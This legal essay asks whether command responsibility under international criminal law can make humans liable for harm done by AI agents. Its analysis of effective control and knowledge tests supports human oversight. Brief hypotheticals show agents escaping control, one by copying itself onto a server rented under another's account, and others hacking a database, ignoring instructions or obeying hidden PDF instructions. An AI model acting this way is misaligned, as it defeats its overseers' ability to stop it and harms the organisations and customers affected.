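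### Whether language-model agents are different

An agent built on a language model seems less like a weapon than any of these systems. Its supervisor instructs it in words, and it can ask for clarification. The organisation may give it a role, an identity and permissions of its own, and it may delegate work to other agents and check what they produce. Scharf and Bazzy justify the term "digital subordinate" by calling AI a "decision-shaping actor within the chain of command", and that phrase fits such an agent better than it fits Lavender.

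Some of Spadaro's arguments are weaker for AI agents. The comparison with artillery is much less apt because an agent, unlike a gun, can be told the purpose of its task. If a manager tells an AI purchasing agent to keep the office stocked without wasting money, the agent has to interpret a vague order and apply it to cases the manager never thought of, which is much of what commanders train soldiers to do. It is less clear whether an agent has anything like a basic morality, though developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which produces at least some of the same behaviour.

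The idea that a machine can have knowledge also becomes more plausible. Before it moves a customer's money, an agent may write that the money belongs to the customer and that she has not agreed to the transfer. If a human employee wrote this, a court would treat it as strong evidence of a guilty mind. According to Coco, however, criminal responsibility requires conscious awareness, and a written chain of reasoning does not prove that an agent has any.

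Sassòli distinguishes between those who have legal duties and things that do not. An AI agent, however articulate, has no more legal duties than a torpedo. States could give agents legal personality, as they have done with companies, and Spadaro accepts that autonomous weapons may one day receive it. But she notes that companies cannot be held responsible under German criminal law because they cannot be blameworthy, so legal personality might not be enough to make an agent criminally responsible.

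Agents that direct other agents most resemble commanders, but they are the hardest to fit into the doctrine. Responsible command assumes a human at every level who can answer for the level below. If an agent divides a job among 20 subagents and one of them breaks into a supplier's database, no court could try the directing agent as a superior. The nearest human might be several levels up and might not know that the subagent existed. In an army, the levels in between would be filled by people, such as a sergeant and a lieutenant, each with their own duties.

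### The UN negotiations

States could settle the question for weapons by treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and what they have agreed so far treats these systems as equipment. In 2019 the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, affirmed that the systems should not be anthropomorphised and that humans must remain responsible, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Coco cites the same draft in support of keeping humans responsible.

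The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva in November, did not start those negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference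 instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate's text was cut back on the last night. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m. The mandate still goes a little further than the previous one, which covered only "a set of elements of an instrument" (as quoted in United Nations, 2025).

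A UN treaty on autonomous weapons is unlikely before the end of 2028, and nothing in the drafts suggests it would treat a weapon as a subordinate. It also would not cover agents that buy stationery or write code.

### The human who misuses the agent

Command responsibility can still apply to the superior of a person who uses an AI system to commit a crime, as Spadaro, Coco, and Buchan and Tsagourias all accept. The user is the subordinate, and the AI system is her instrument. Her superior is liable if the prosecution proves the usual three elements.

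In a hypothetical case, an analyst works at a data company whose client is a government at war with an ethnic minority. She tells an AI agent to search phone records and list the home addresses of the minority's leaders so that a militia can find and kill them. Her manager reads the request and lets it run, and the militia uses the list. The agent has done nearly all the analyst's work, but she supplied the intent, and a court could convict her of assisting the killings. Assisting is enough for command responsibility, since Spadaro notes that the subordinate's crime can consist of helping somebody else commit one. The manager could then be liable as a civilian superior.

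In this arrangement, the person who supervises the agent is the subordinate, and her own supervisor is the superior. This differs from the analogy in which the agent is the soldier and its supervisor is the officer.

It is also seriously limited, because a user who lacks the mental element of the crime has committed no crime for which her superior could be responsible. Spadaro says this may well be the outcome the first time an autonomous weapon malfunctions and hits civilians. After that, both the operator and the superior are on notice. The superior may have to take the weapon out of service until it is fixed, and may be liable if he lets the operator keep using it.

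Even this may fail at the ICC, whose judges generally require the accused to have been virtually certain that a consequence would follow. An operator who knows that a system gets one target in ten wrong is not virtually certain that it will get the next one wrong. Spadaro notes that recklessness is enough for some war crimes under Additional Protocol I, so the result may depend on the charge. A programmer could also be the guilty subordinate, but the prosecution would have to link work done perhaps years before the war to a particular crime.

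This route therefore works for deliberate misuse, and perhaps for someone who keeps using a system known to be faulty. It does not help when a supervisor gives a harmless instruction and the agent carries it out in a harmful way that nobody expected. People who worry about a responsibility gap have this case in mind.

### Present law and possible rules

As the law stands, an AI agent is very probably not a subordinate under Article 28, and what it does on its own is not an underlying crime. Buchan and Tsagourias make the best case for the opposite view, but to accept it, a criminal court would have to stretch the meaning of both "subordinates" and "crimes" to a defendant's disadvantage. Their argument also covers only military commanders, so accepting it would not by itself make an office supervisor liable.

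States could amend the Rome Statute, agree on a new treaty, or gradually change customary law through their army manuals and penal codes. Spadaro doubts that this would be necessary or useful. She fears that whoever was nominally in control would always be liable as a superior, on a standard of mere negligence. She would rather ensure that a human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does.

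Her fear is about convicting people of war crimes. A civilian regulator that borrowed the doctrine's tests would not need to decide whether the agent is a person or has a mind. But the underlying crime also defines what a superior must prevent and limits his liability to serious wrongs. A civilian rule would need another way to do both, and it could not simply refer to offences like fraud and theft, because they depend on dishonesty, which is a state of mind.

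It would have to list events, such as a payment that nobody authorised, the deletion of records without approval, or entry into another organisation's computers. This is close to Buchan and Tsagourias's proposal to identify a crime by the act alone. Their proposal is more persuasive as advice to a legislature, which can define a wrong this way, than as a reading of Article 28.

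## The effective-control test

A civilian rule need not assume that an AI agent commits crimes, but it could hardly work without a test of control, because it would be unfair to penalise a supervisor over an agent she had no power to stop. Since the 1990s, international judges have been working out how much power over other people makes someone answerable for them, and much of that work applies to software. Awkwardly, the test may also leave people who give up control of their agents with less to answer for.

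### Power and influence

Zejnil Delalić commanded a tactical group of the Bosnian army, and prosecutors alleged that this gave him authority over the Čelebići camp. According to IWPR, a news service that covered the tribunal, the trial judges acquitted him because he did not have enough command and control over the camp and its guards. The prosecutors appealed, arguing that the ability to influence the perpetrators should be enough.

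The appeal judges disagreed and upheld the acquittal, according to the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001). The IRMCT, which took over the tribunals' remaining work, reproduces the key passage in *Effective control v. substantial influence*. The judges held that "substantial influence" is not enough if it falls short of the material ability to prevent or punish, because they found too little support for that standard in the practice of states and courts. Their reasoning concerned customary law as it stood, so a legislature remains free to base civilian duties on influence.

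The distinction also helped Dario Kordić. His trial judges described him as a civilian politician with "tremendous influence and power in Central Bosnia". Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to international criminal law, quotes their finding that he played an important role in military matters and at times even issued orders. The judges still held that he lacked effective control over the Bosnian Croat forces, and instead convicted him for his own part in the crimes.

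Many people have this kind of influence over a company's AI agents. A consultant recommends the product, a director demands faster results, and a colleague writes instructions that everyone else copies. Quite possibly, none of them could stop an agent that was deleting customer records.

### Rank and orders are only evidence

Formal authority is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prove control, as the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges put it in a ruling included in the IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*. Ordering a crime does not by itself prove control either. Ephrem Setako was a lieutenant colonel who ran the legal affairs division of Rwanda's defence ministry. People at a military camp carried out two sets of killings on his orders, but the judges held that this was not sufficient to make him their superior. Ordering a crime is a separate form of liability. By the same logic, an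 employee does not become an agent's superior merely because it carries out her instruction, though she may well be responsible for the instruction.

Grégoire Ndahimana, a Rwandan mayor, told a communal policeman to escort a Tutsi refugee to safety, assigned others to guard a convent, and later demoted one of their officers. The police obeyed him, and the judges at his trial treated this as evidence that he controlled them. A supervisor's successful interventions could likewise be evidence that she controls an agent. If the logs show that the agent stopped all nine times she paused it, she will find it hard to argue that she could not have paused it the tenth time.

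The judges also distinguished control over perpetrators from a general power to stop crime. In the case of Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian general, they gave the example of a police officer, who may be able to prevent and punish crimes in his district without being the superior of everyone who commits them. A superior must be above the perpetrators in a formal or informal hierarchy.

### The unit that nobody seemed to command

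Enver Hadžihasanović commanded the Bosnian army's 3rd Corps. El Mujahedin, a detachment of foreign Muslim fighters that fought alongside the corps, committed crimes at the Orašac prison camp. Trial judges convicted Hadžihasanović over those crimes in 2006. Appeal judges overturned that part of the verdict in 2008, even though the detachment was formally under his authority, as JURIST's *ICTY appeals judgment in Hadzihasanovic & Kubura case striking* (2008) points out.

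The trial judges had some plausible arguments that Hadžihasanović was in charge of the detachment. It took part in several operations in September and October 1993, within a framework the corps had set, and the corps gained a military advantage from it. They also inferred that he was in charge from their finding that no other authority was.

The appeal judges found none of this persuasive. IWPR's *Bosnian Commanders' Jail Terms Cut* quotes the presiding judge, Fausto Pocar, as saying that joint combat did not necessarily show a "material ability to prevent or punish" crimes. The appeal judges considered the benefit to the corps irrelevant to whether its commander controlled the fighters. They also refused to infer control from the lack of any other commander, because control "cannot be established by process of elimination". The ICTY's press release adds that the relationship between the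 corps and the detachment was "close to overt hostility", since the corps could have controlled the detachment only by attacking it.

Suppose a supermarket lets a wholesaler's AI agent place orders in its stock system. The supermarket benefits from the agent and works with it every day, and perhaps nobody at the wholesaler is watching it. On the reasoning in Hadžihasanović, these facts don't make the supermarket the agent's superior. The supermarket can lock the agent out of the stock system, but it can't change what the agent does anywhere else. If nobody is supervising the agent, that is a good reason to appoint someone, but it doesn't show who had the power to stop the agent.

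### The ten indicators

In its 2016 judgment on Jean-Pierre Bemba, an ICC trial chamber listed ten factors, drawn from earlier cases, that may indicate effective control. Most have a rough counterpart in the work of supervising AI agents.

| Indicator | Nearest counterpart for an agent supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Official position and the tasks actually carried out | Job description, and what the supervisor does in practice |
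| 2. Power to issue orders | Setting the agent's goals and instructions |
| 3. Capacity to ensure that orders are followed | Permissions, automatic blocks and checks on the agent's work |
| 4. Capacity to move units or change the command structure | Reassigning an agent, or changing which agents direct which |
| 5. Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline, and to start investigations | Replacing or removing the agent, and examining its logs |
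| 6. Authority to send forces into hostilities and withdraw them | Starting and stopping the agent |
| 7. Independent access to, and control over, the means to wage war | Control of passwords, tools and computing power |
| 8. Control over finances | Limits on what the agent can spend, and on what it costs to run |
| 9. Capacity to represent the forces to outsiders | None that reveals much about control |
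| 10. Representing the movement's ideology, with a public profile | None |

Spadaro calls the list largely anthropocentric, arguing that ideology, outside dealings, promotion and discipline are relevant only to humans. This supports her case that a weapon is not a subordinate. It matters less when measuring only how much power a supervisor has, since people can have excellent control over ordinary tools. The judges called the indicators "more a matter of evidence than of substantive law", so a supervisor can lack a public profile and still control her agents.

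The loss of discipline is more serious, because a commander can have effective control through the power either to prevent crimes or to punish them, and nobody can punish an agent. A commander whose men kill prisoners while he is asleep can have them arrested in the morning. The ICC also counts the ability to refer the matter to the authorities, but anyone who notices a faulty agent can report it, so that ability would not single out its supervisor. Only prevention is left, so a supervisor who can only act afterwards has much less of what the test requires than a commander in the same position. Shutting the agent down may prevent another incident, but it does not address the one that has already happened.

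Some other powers are stronger over software than over soldiers. A soldier can refuse an order to put down his rifle, but a supervisor can revoke an agent's password without its cooperation. She can also test the agent on the same task a hundred times before giving it access to a real account, and replace it overnight with another that does the job equally well. Buchan and Tsagourias note that in a related area of law, judges treat the ease of replacing subordinates as evidence of a superior's power.

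This suggests that a court or regulator should give more weight to what the supervisor can block than to what she can tell the agent. The ICTY found that the Croat general Tihomir Blaškić had issued humanitarian orders to troops, but held that this alone did not prove he controlled them. An instruction to "comply with all applicable laws" at the top of an agent's prompt may likewise help, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have stopped the agent from breaking the law. Giving the agent no means of reaching a bank account is much better evidence of control.

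The ICC judges also listed three signs that control is missing: someone else has exclusive authority over the forces, the forces disregard the accused's orders, or the chain of command is weak or malfunctioning. For an AI agent, the first sign might be that only the vendor can switch it off. The third might be that an alert goes to a former employee's inbox. Buchan and Tsagourias wrongly attribute a fourth sign to the same judgment, intermediaries who prevent a commander from exercising control. The judges called the presence of intermediaries "immaterial" as long as the commander in fact controls the forces.

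### Where control fails

Control depends partly on time. Buchan and Tsagourias observe that an autonomous cyber weapon may act so quickly, and send back so much data, that its commander can neither supervise it nor intervene. Office agents are usually slower but pose a similar problem. Suppose a supervisor needs five minutes to see an alert, understand it and stop the agent. She has control over payments that are held for an hour before they leave the bank, but very little over payments that leave at once. The agent is the same in both cases, so it would be better to assess control over each kind of action than over the agent in general. A deployer can often restore control over dangerous actions by delaying them.

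Supervising many agents has much the same effect. If one person supervises 20 agents and each takes four actions a minute, she has three quarters of a second for each action. She cannot review every action herself and has to rely on samples, automatic checks or alerts.

Reports about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, suggest what happens when people try to review everything. At 20 seconds per name, one analyst could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, it would take roughly ten years of full-time work. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that commanders demanded faster identification of targets after the 7 October 2023 attacks, and that one intelligence officer described being pressed to "bring us more targets". Each analyst could still reject a name, but the pace left little time to find a reason to do so.

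Anthropic's figures on Claude Code are more encouraging, since the experienced users who checked fewer steps also interrupted the agent more often. So people can intervene without checking every step. But a count of interruptions does not show how many harmful actions went unnoticed, or whether people who watch one coding agent closely could do the same with 20. These users were also working on their own tasks, so they probably knew what the result should look like, while an employee who monitors other people's agents may not.

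A court would probably treat an overloaded supervisor differently from a complacent one. The ICTY's appeal judges said in the Popović case that assessing material ability means considering everything that might impede a superior, which seems to include a flood of alerts. Automation bias is harder to plead, because a supervisor who approved every request on the strength of the agent's past record was still able to refuse. Scharf and Bazzy argue that designers often build this bias into a system, for instance through an interface that steers people towards accepting its recommendations. If so, the designer deserves some of the blame, but the supervisor still had the power to refuse.

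A supervisor can also lose control because of where the agent is running, as with the Stuxnet worm on its closed network. Scharf and Bazzy mention reports of Russian-made Lancet-3 drones that still engaged targets after losing communication. A civilian agent could escape its supervisor's control by starting a copy of itself on a server rented under someone else's account. If she then revoked every password she had issued, the copy would keep running. She could ask the company that owns the server to shut it down, but being able to ask gives her at most influence, rather than effective control.

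An AI agent exceeding its instructions is weaker evidence of lost control than troops disobeying orders. In the Halilović case, the judges could treat the troops' failure to follow Halilović's orders as evidence that he did not control them, because orders are a commander's main means of control. A supervisor of software has means that do not depend on obedience. If an agent ignores an instruction not to contact customers, but its supervisor can still cut off its email account, she has effective control over its emails. She has lost that control if the agent finds a second account and keeps emailing customers.

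### Less control, less liability

Heather Roff, who works on the ethics and law of autonomous weapons, argued in 2014 that the control requirement would excuse leaders precisely because they could not control the machines. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof reported in 2016 that some writers saw this as a loophole that would let commanders authorise force without having to take responsibility for it.

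Two hypothetical firms use agents to pay their suppliers. At the first, a supervisor approves every payment above £1,000 and can freeze the account at any time. The second gives its agent full access to the account, with no limit, no delay and no way to interrupt a run once it has begun. Both agents send £200,000 to a fraudster in a series of large payments. The first firm's supervisor clearly had effective control, so her liability depends on what she knew and did. The second firm's supervisor can argue that he had no control. If he is right, a rule copied from Article 28 would not cover him, and a firm that cared only about avoiding liability would have a reason to remove its supervisors' ability to stop an agent.

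The problem is narrower than it looks, because the test concerns what the supervisor was able to do, and a supervisor does not lose control in the legal sense just by failing to pay attention. If the second firm had a way to freeze the account but nobody learned how it worked, the supervisor may still have had the material ability to use it.

An autonomous agent can also be under control. For example, it can work alone for a week inside a test database it cannot leave. Buchan and Tsagourias make a similar point about weapons. They argue that a commander keeps effective control of a weapon that chooses its own targets if its programming confines it to certain networks for a limited time, and if he can monitor it and abort the operation. The perverse result remains only in cases where the means of control did not exist when someone needed them, such as when an agent acts too fast to interrupt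 or runs on a machine nobody can reach.

It also matters who gave up control. If a director buys an agent without an off switch to save money, and then puts an employee in charge of it, the director made that choice, not the employee. She can object, as Justice Murphy did on Yamashita's behalf, to being blamed for failing to exercise control that others had made impossible. A rule that treated her as having control, to stop people from avoiding liability by giving it up, would punish the wrong person.

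### Is deployment itself the breach?

The obvious reply is that deploying something one cannot control is itself the wrongful act. Buchan and Tsagourias think a reasonable commander would not release a weapon into an environment where he has no control over it, cannot reliably predict how it will act, or has not tested it. They also say his duty to control the weapon continues after launch.

The trial judges in Hadžihasanović made almost the same argument about the foreign fighters. They wrote that nothing had forced the corps to use the detachment in combat, so its commanders accepted the consequences and "inevitably assumed full responsibility for them". The appeal judges did not think this helped to prove control. They said that using such a unit might lead to some form of responsibility if the prosecution set it out properly in the indictment, but that Hadžihasanović could be liable as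 a superior only if the fighters were in fact his subordinates.

That seems to defeat the reply as a reading of existing law. One could try to distinguish the case on the ground that the 3rd Corps was never shown to have controlled the fighters, whereas a company usually has complete control over an agent until it starts the agent, and could prevent everything that follows by not starting it. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the deployer had the material ability to prevent the harm and gave it up.

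The argument that control at launch is enough for liability depends on how soon the harm follows. Buchan and Tsagourias cite a decision by ICC pre-trial judges that a commander is liable only if he still had control when the crimes were imminent. If a commander releases a program that attacks a hospital's network within seconds, his control at launch may be enough. If an agent runs for three weeks before it does anything harmful, it is difficult to say that the harm was imminent when somebody started it. The argument therefore works best for short, self-contained tasks, which are not the agent tasks that worry people most.

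The reply works much better as a pattern for a new civilian duty. A legislature could make it a breach to deploy an agent for certain purposes without a tested means of stopping it. The claim against the second firm would then be about its decision to use the agent without one, and nobody would have to prove control at the time of the payments. Firms would also have a reason to keep the off switch, because removing it would create liability. The appeal judges left roughly this option open when they said that using an uncontrolled unit might be a separate ground of responsibility.

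Such a duty would need limits. If "control" meant the ability to prevent every possible harm, hardly anyone could lawfully use an agent, because even sending an email is irreversible. The duty should apply only to actions that are both serious and hard to reverse, such as making large payments or deleting the only copy of a file. It should also excuse firms that lose control despite taking reasonable care. If a firm tested its off switch every month and the switch failed because of an undisclosed fault in the vendor's software, the firm did not choose to lose control, and it is difficult to see what else it should have done. The same might be true if an attacker hijacked the agent, although a firm that had given the agent far more access than its task required would have a weaker excuse.

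The person who breaks this duty would usually be whoever decided to deploy the agent, who in a large company is rarely the employee who monitors it.

### Several people with some control

Control over an agent usually lies with several people, which international law allows. Bemba's lawyers argued that his troops had passed to the command of the Central African authorities, and the ICC judges answered that Article 28 does not require sole or exclusive control. One commander's effective control does not necessarily exclude another's, and courts can hold several superiors responsible for the same crimes, provided each meets the test individually.

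Buchan and Tsagourias consider how this test would apply to programmers. Those who work within the military chain of command help the commander to exercise control, for example by updating the weapon and keeping the commander informed. However much they influence the weapon, they very rarely have effective control themselves, because they don't decide when to launch it, what its overall aims are or when to withdraw it.

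Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a programmer outside the chain of command could occasionally be a commander in his own right. For example, if a programmer supplies the weapon's operating scenarios in advance, and the officer decides when and how to use it but relies on the programming without question, both might have effective control. They consider this very exceptional, and they exclude manufacturers, developers, the officials who authorise a weapon for military use, and programmers further down the line.

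Excluding developers seems right for a weapon that never returns to its manufacturer, and for an AI model that a company downloads and runs on its own machines. It fits less well where the agent's model runs on the developer's servers, as many commercial models do. That developer takes part in every step the agent takes, and may be able to monitor it, change the model or suspend the customer's account. This is a continuing power to prevent harm that manufacturers don't normally have.

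Still, the power to suspend accounts is a blunt one, because the developer may see that an agent is moving money without knowing whether the customer wanted it moved. The developer is rather like the police officer in the Halilović judgment, who can step in when he sees a crime but does not direct the people in his district. A developer that can suspend any account for abuse probably ought to have some duties as a result, but they would be more like a police officer's duties than a commander's.

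The deployer usually comes closest to the position of a superior, since it decides what the agent is for and what it can access. A user who gives the agent a task has less power. If she can interrupt it, she has effective control over that task while she is there. But she has little control over what it does after she closes the window if she cannot change its permissions or stop it then.

An agent that directs other agents lengthens the chain of command without adding a person who could answer for the level below. Spadaro quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that someone can transfer an obligation to another responsible human, but then has a duty to oversee that person. The supervisor of an agent that manages 20 subagents has not transferred an obligation to another human, and so remains the nearest person who can answer for all 21 agents.

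Whether a supervisor has effective control over subagents depends on what she can do in practice, because the number of layers between a commander and the perpetrators makes no difference in itself. If she stops the agent directing them and the subagents stop too, she has effective control over them, even if she did not know how many there were. If each subagent has its own password and continues with its part of the job, the chain of command has malfunctioned in the ICC's sense. A deployer can find out which will happen by testing this before the agents do any real work.

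### If everyone is a commander

Scharf and Bazzy go much further than Buchan and Tsagourias by proposing to treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders too. One of their examples is a developer who trains a targeting model mostly on images of people of colour because of a prejudiced belief that they are more likely to be terrorists. His choice affects every recommendation the model later makes, perhaps more than any field officer does.

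The developer in this example has done something seriously wrong. But the argument for calling him a commander is that he shaped the outcome, and the prosecution in Čelebići lost with a very similar argument about influence. Once the model is in use, he may have no way to stop even one strike. Any liability should be for what he did when he built the model.

Having so many commanders also creates a practical risk. If a developer, a buyer, an operator and two managers all have the same duty to supervise an agent, each may reasonably assume that one of the others is watching it. After an accident, an investigator could blame any of the five but would have no clear account of what each should have done. In a company, the most junior person might easily end up with the blame.

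*AI Enabled Weapons*, by Jenks and Roff, makes a more disciplined proposal, called "acquisition accountability". The officials who review a weapon and confirm that it complies with the law would have to do so with due diligence. If they approved it and its later violations were objectively foreseeable, they, not the commander, would be criminally liable. This ties liability to a particular decision by people who could have decided otherwise. In a company, the equivalent of a liable official would be a manager who approves an agent without checking that anyone can stop it.

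Commanders should not be excused completely, however. An officer who sees an approved weapon hit the wrong building and can withdraw it has effective control from then on, whatever the procurement office did. The same is true of an office supervisor who inherits a badly chosen agent but can switch it off.

Neither proposal deals with the case where one party has the necessary information and another has the power to act on it. Suppose a travel company uses a vendor's agent to handle refunds. One evening an employee notices that the agent is refunding customers who never paid, but only the vendor can pause it, and the vendor's support desk opens at nine the next morning. Under a rule modelled on command responsibility, the employee might escape liability for lack of control, and the vendor, which could have stopped the agent in seconds, for lack of knowledge. The duty to arrange control before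 deployment would help if it required the travel company to make sure that whoever receives the alerts can also stop the agent.

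## The knowledge test

In the travel company example, the vendor could have paused the refunds within seconds but did not know anything was wrong. Whether that excuses the vendor depends on what counts as knowledge. International courts have used three tests for military commanders. From hardest to easiest for a prosecutor to meet, they are that the commander knew of the crimes, had reason to know, or should have known. A civilian superior at the ICC faces a separate test, conscious disregard of a clear warning, so the comparison below treats the supervisor as a military commander. It also assumes a civilian rule that lists the agent's possible breaches, such as paying out money without authority, because an agent probably cannot commit a crime.

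### What a commander knew

Commanders seldom leave written proof that they knew of their troops' crimes, so courts may infer this knowledge. A Case Matrix Network collection of rulings lists the usual indications, including how widespread the crimes were, whether similar crimes followed the same method, which officers took part and where the commander was at the time. Buchan and Tsagourias add that knowledge must be the only reasonable inference.

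Tihomir Blaškić complained on appeal that his trial judges had inferred his knowledge almost entirely from his rank, which in his view amounted to strict liability. The ICTY's appeal judges disagreed in 2004, saying the trial judges had treated his position as one indication of knowledge among several. A supervisor's job title also makes it more likely that she saw an alert, but somebody would still have to show that there was an alert and that she normally read alerts of that kind.

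Buchan and Tsagourias imagine a cyber weapon that reports its targets to its commander before attacking them. If the weapon reports a civilian network as a target and then attacks it, they think a court could infer that the commander knew the attack was coming. They would not infer this if the reports were incomplete, unintelligible or too bulky to manage, and they doubt it if the attack came within nanoseconds of the report. The inference is easier when an office agent posts its plan, someone reads it, and the agent waits for approval before acting.

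### Reason to know

The prosecutors in the Čelebići case wanted "had reason to know" to cover both commanders who had information that pointed to crimes and those who lacked it because they had seriously neglected their duty to obtain it. The ICTY's appeal judges accepted only the first group. They found that customary law imposed no general duty to know, and noted that the post-war courts that mentioned such a duty had also found that the accused had been put on notice. They said a commander who fails to set up a monitoring system may face military discipline, but not necessarily a criminal conviction. But if a commander had the means to find out and deliberately avoided doing so, a court may presume that he knew.

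The judges held that the information can be general or oral and need not come from a monitoring system. A commander who has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission, may have enough information to meet the test. He need not have read a report for it to count, as long as it was available to him.

The trial judges in Blaškić had gone further in 2000, ruling that ignorance is no defence if it results from the commander's negligence. On appeal, even the prosecution conceded that this was a mistake, and the appeal judges restored the Čelebići reading.

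Later rulings, many of which appear in IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, dealt with how strong the warning must be and what it must be about. General Pavle Strugar's forces had already shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik when he ordered an attack on Srđ, the hill above it. His trial judges found that he had notice of "a real and obvious prospect" that his men would shell the town again, but they thought this insufficient until the attack had begun and the risk had grown. The appeal judges said this was an error of law. The information must be alarming enough to put the commander on notice of a risk and to justify further inquiry, but it need not show a substantial likelihood of crimes.

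The superior's information must also relate to the type of crime committed. In the case of Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison camp, the appeal judges explained that information about beatings does not by itself give a superior reason to know of torture. Torture requires a prohibited purpose, such as forcing a confession, and the superior must have at least some general information about that purpose too. Similarly, complaints that an AI agent is rude to customers would not put its supervisor on notice that it might empty their accounts.

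### One's own subordinates

Ignace Bagilishema was the mayor of Mabanza, a commune in Rwanda, during the 1994 genocide. The ICTR (2002), the UN tribunal for Rwanda, unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal against his acquittal. Its judges distinguished between information about the general situation in the country and information that put him on notice that his own subordinates might commit crimes. A mayor would almost certainly have known that people were killing Tutsi across Rwanda, but he could not have learned from this what the men under his control were about to do.

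As with commanders, general knowledge of the risks should not count as notice for supervisors of AI agents. Anyone who follows the news knows that agents sometimes delete the wrong files or obey instructions hidden in a web page. If that were enough, everyone who used an agent would have reason to know of every breach, and the test would no longer separate careful supervisors from careless ones. A report from the accounts department that a supervisor's agent has paid the same invoice twice is much more specific.

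The hard cases lie between these two. Suppose the vendor announces that the model behind her agent tends to follow instructions hidden in PDF files, but her agent has never done so. An officer who hears that soldiers in another division are looting learns little about his own men. But two agents that run on the same model, with the same tools and similar instructions, are more like one soldier serving in two places. The vendor's announcement should count as notice to every customer whose agent opens PDFs from strangers. She would learn little from it if her agent only reads files written by her staff.

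### Should have known

For commanders, Article 28 uses the phrase "should have known", which the Red Cross had proposed in the 1970s and states had then rejected. The ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) sent Bemba to trial and gave the phrase a broad meaning. In a passage quoted by Buchan and Tsagourias, the judges found "more of an active duty" to secure knowledge of what the troops were doing and to inquire, whether or not any information was available at the time. A commander can therefore fail the test by negligently not finding out. A defence of a test below actual knowledge, in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, quotes the law professor Roger Clark, who thought that requiring actual knowledge would be "an invitation to the commander to see and hear no evil".

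International Justice Monitor, which reports on international trials, published a sharp criticism of the judges for relying on a paragraph of the Blaškić trial judgment without mentioning that the appeal judges had rejected it. The criticism is fair, but the judges' conclusion may still be right, because the Blaškić appeal was about the words "had reason to know" in the ICTY's statute, and the Rome Statute uses different words. A better reason for caution is that the ICC made this ruling before the trial, and according to Buchan and Tsagourias the trial judges did not address the point.

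The Čelebići appeal judges remarked that "had reason to know" is not materially different from "should have known", as some post-war courts applied it, if the first test requires a commander with general information to inquire further. The difference between the tests matters most when a commander has no information at all.

Buchan and Tsagourias describe what the stricter duty would mean for cyber weapons. A commander could not use his poor grasp of technology as an excuse. If he did not install available software that better distinguishes civilian networks from military ones, he should have known that the old version was more likely to attack civilians. If he let the weapon update itself, he would have to limit which updates it could install. But he only has to know what a reasonable commander would have known, so he is not liable if he inquires properly and reaches a reasonable but wrong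 conclusion.

### More logs than anyone can read

A supervisor with 20 agents that each take four actions a minute will have 38,400 new log entries at the end of an eight-hour day. Suppose the logs are complete, so every breach is somewhere in them. The table gives the likely results for her and for colleagues with worse logs.

| What the supervisor had | Knew | Had reason to know | Should have known |
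| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An alert about the breach, which she read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same alert, unopened in her inbox | Not on that alone | Yes | Yes |
| One harmful entry among 38,400, with nothing to mark it out | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A pattern that a small sample would have revealed, but she took no sample | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| No logs, through carelessness | No | No, without some other warning | Probably |
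| No logs, because she did not want to find out | A court may presume so | Yes, on the same presumption | Yes |

The third row is less obvious than it seems. The Čelebići judges said that information need only be available, and a log entry is available. On a literal reading, a supervisor with complete logs would have reason to know of everything her agents have done. That reading would give firms a perverse incentive to log nothing, since failing to set up monitoring is not in itself enough for criminal liability.

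The judges probably didn't mean this. They also said that a court must consider the superior's specific situation at the time, and later courts have asked whether the information was "sufficiently alarming". A log entry that looks like 38,399 others does not alarm anyone. The Hostages judges could treat Field Marshal List as knowing what was in the reports that reached his headquarters because a staff had sorted and written them for him. A raw log is closer to the radio traffic of an entire army. Notice should come from information that has already been sorted, such as an alert, a weekly count of failed transactions, or a customer complaint.

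Even so, the supervisor cannot simply wait for alerts. When Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the Rwandan radio station RTLM, appealed against his conviction, the judges considered it irrelevant that nobody had denounced the broadcasts as crimes at the time. He still had reason to know of a significant risk that the station's journalists would incite serious crimes against Tutsi. Similarly, if a supervisor can see that an agent has started moving money at three in the morning, the software's failure to flag the entry is no excuse.

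A supervisor who can't read everything can read a random sample. If 1% of the agents' actions are harmful and she reads 200, she has about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only one of the day's 38,400 actions is harmful, her sample has about a 0.5% chance of including it. A supervisor who never samples should have known about the 1% problem, but it would be unfair to blame her for missing the single action. If one action could do serious damage, she needs an automatic check for that kind of action, because sampling will probably miss it.

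### Late, unreadable and self-written reports

Suppose an agent reports at 6 p.m. that it deleted a client's records at noon. The supervisor did not know at noon, so the report cannot make her responsible for failing to prevent that deletion. Buchan and Tsagourias note that a commander who receives such a report knows from then on that a crime has occurred. Since nobody can punish an agent, the report is useful to its supervisor mainly as a warning that the agent may delete another client's records. If she chose to receive only daily reports from an agent that can do serious damage in an hour, she partly caused the delay, and that would count against her under "should have known".

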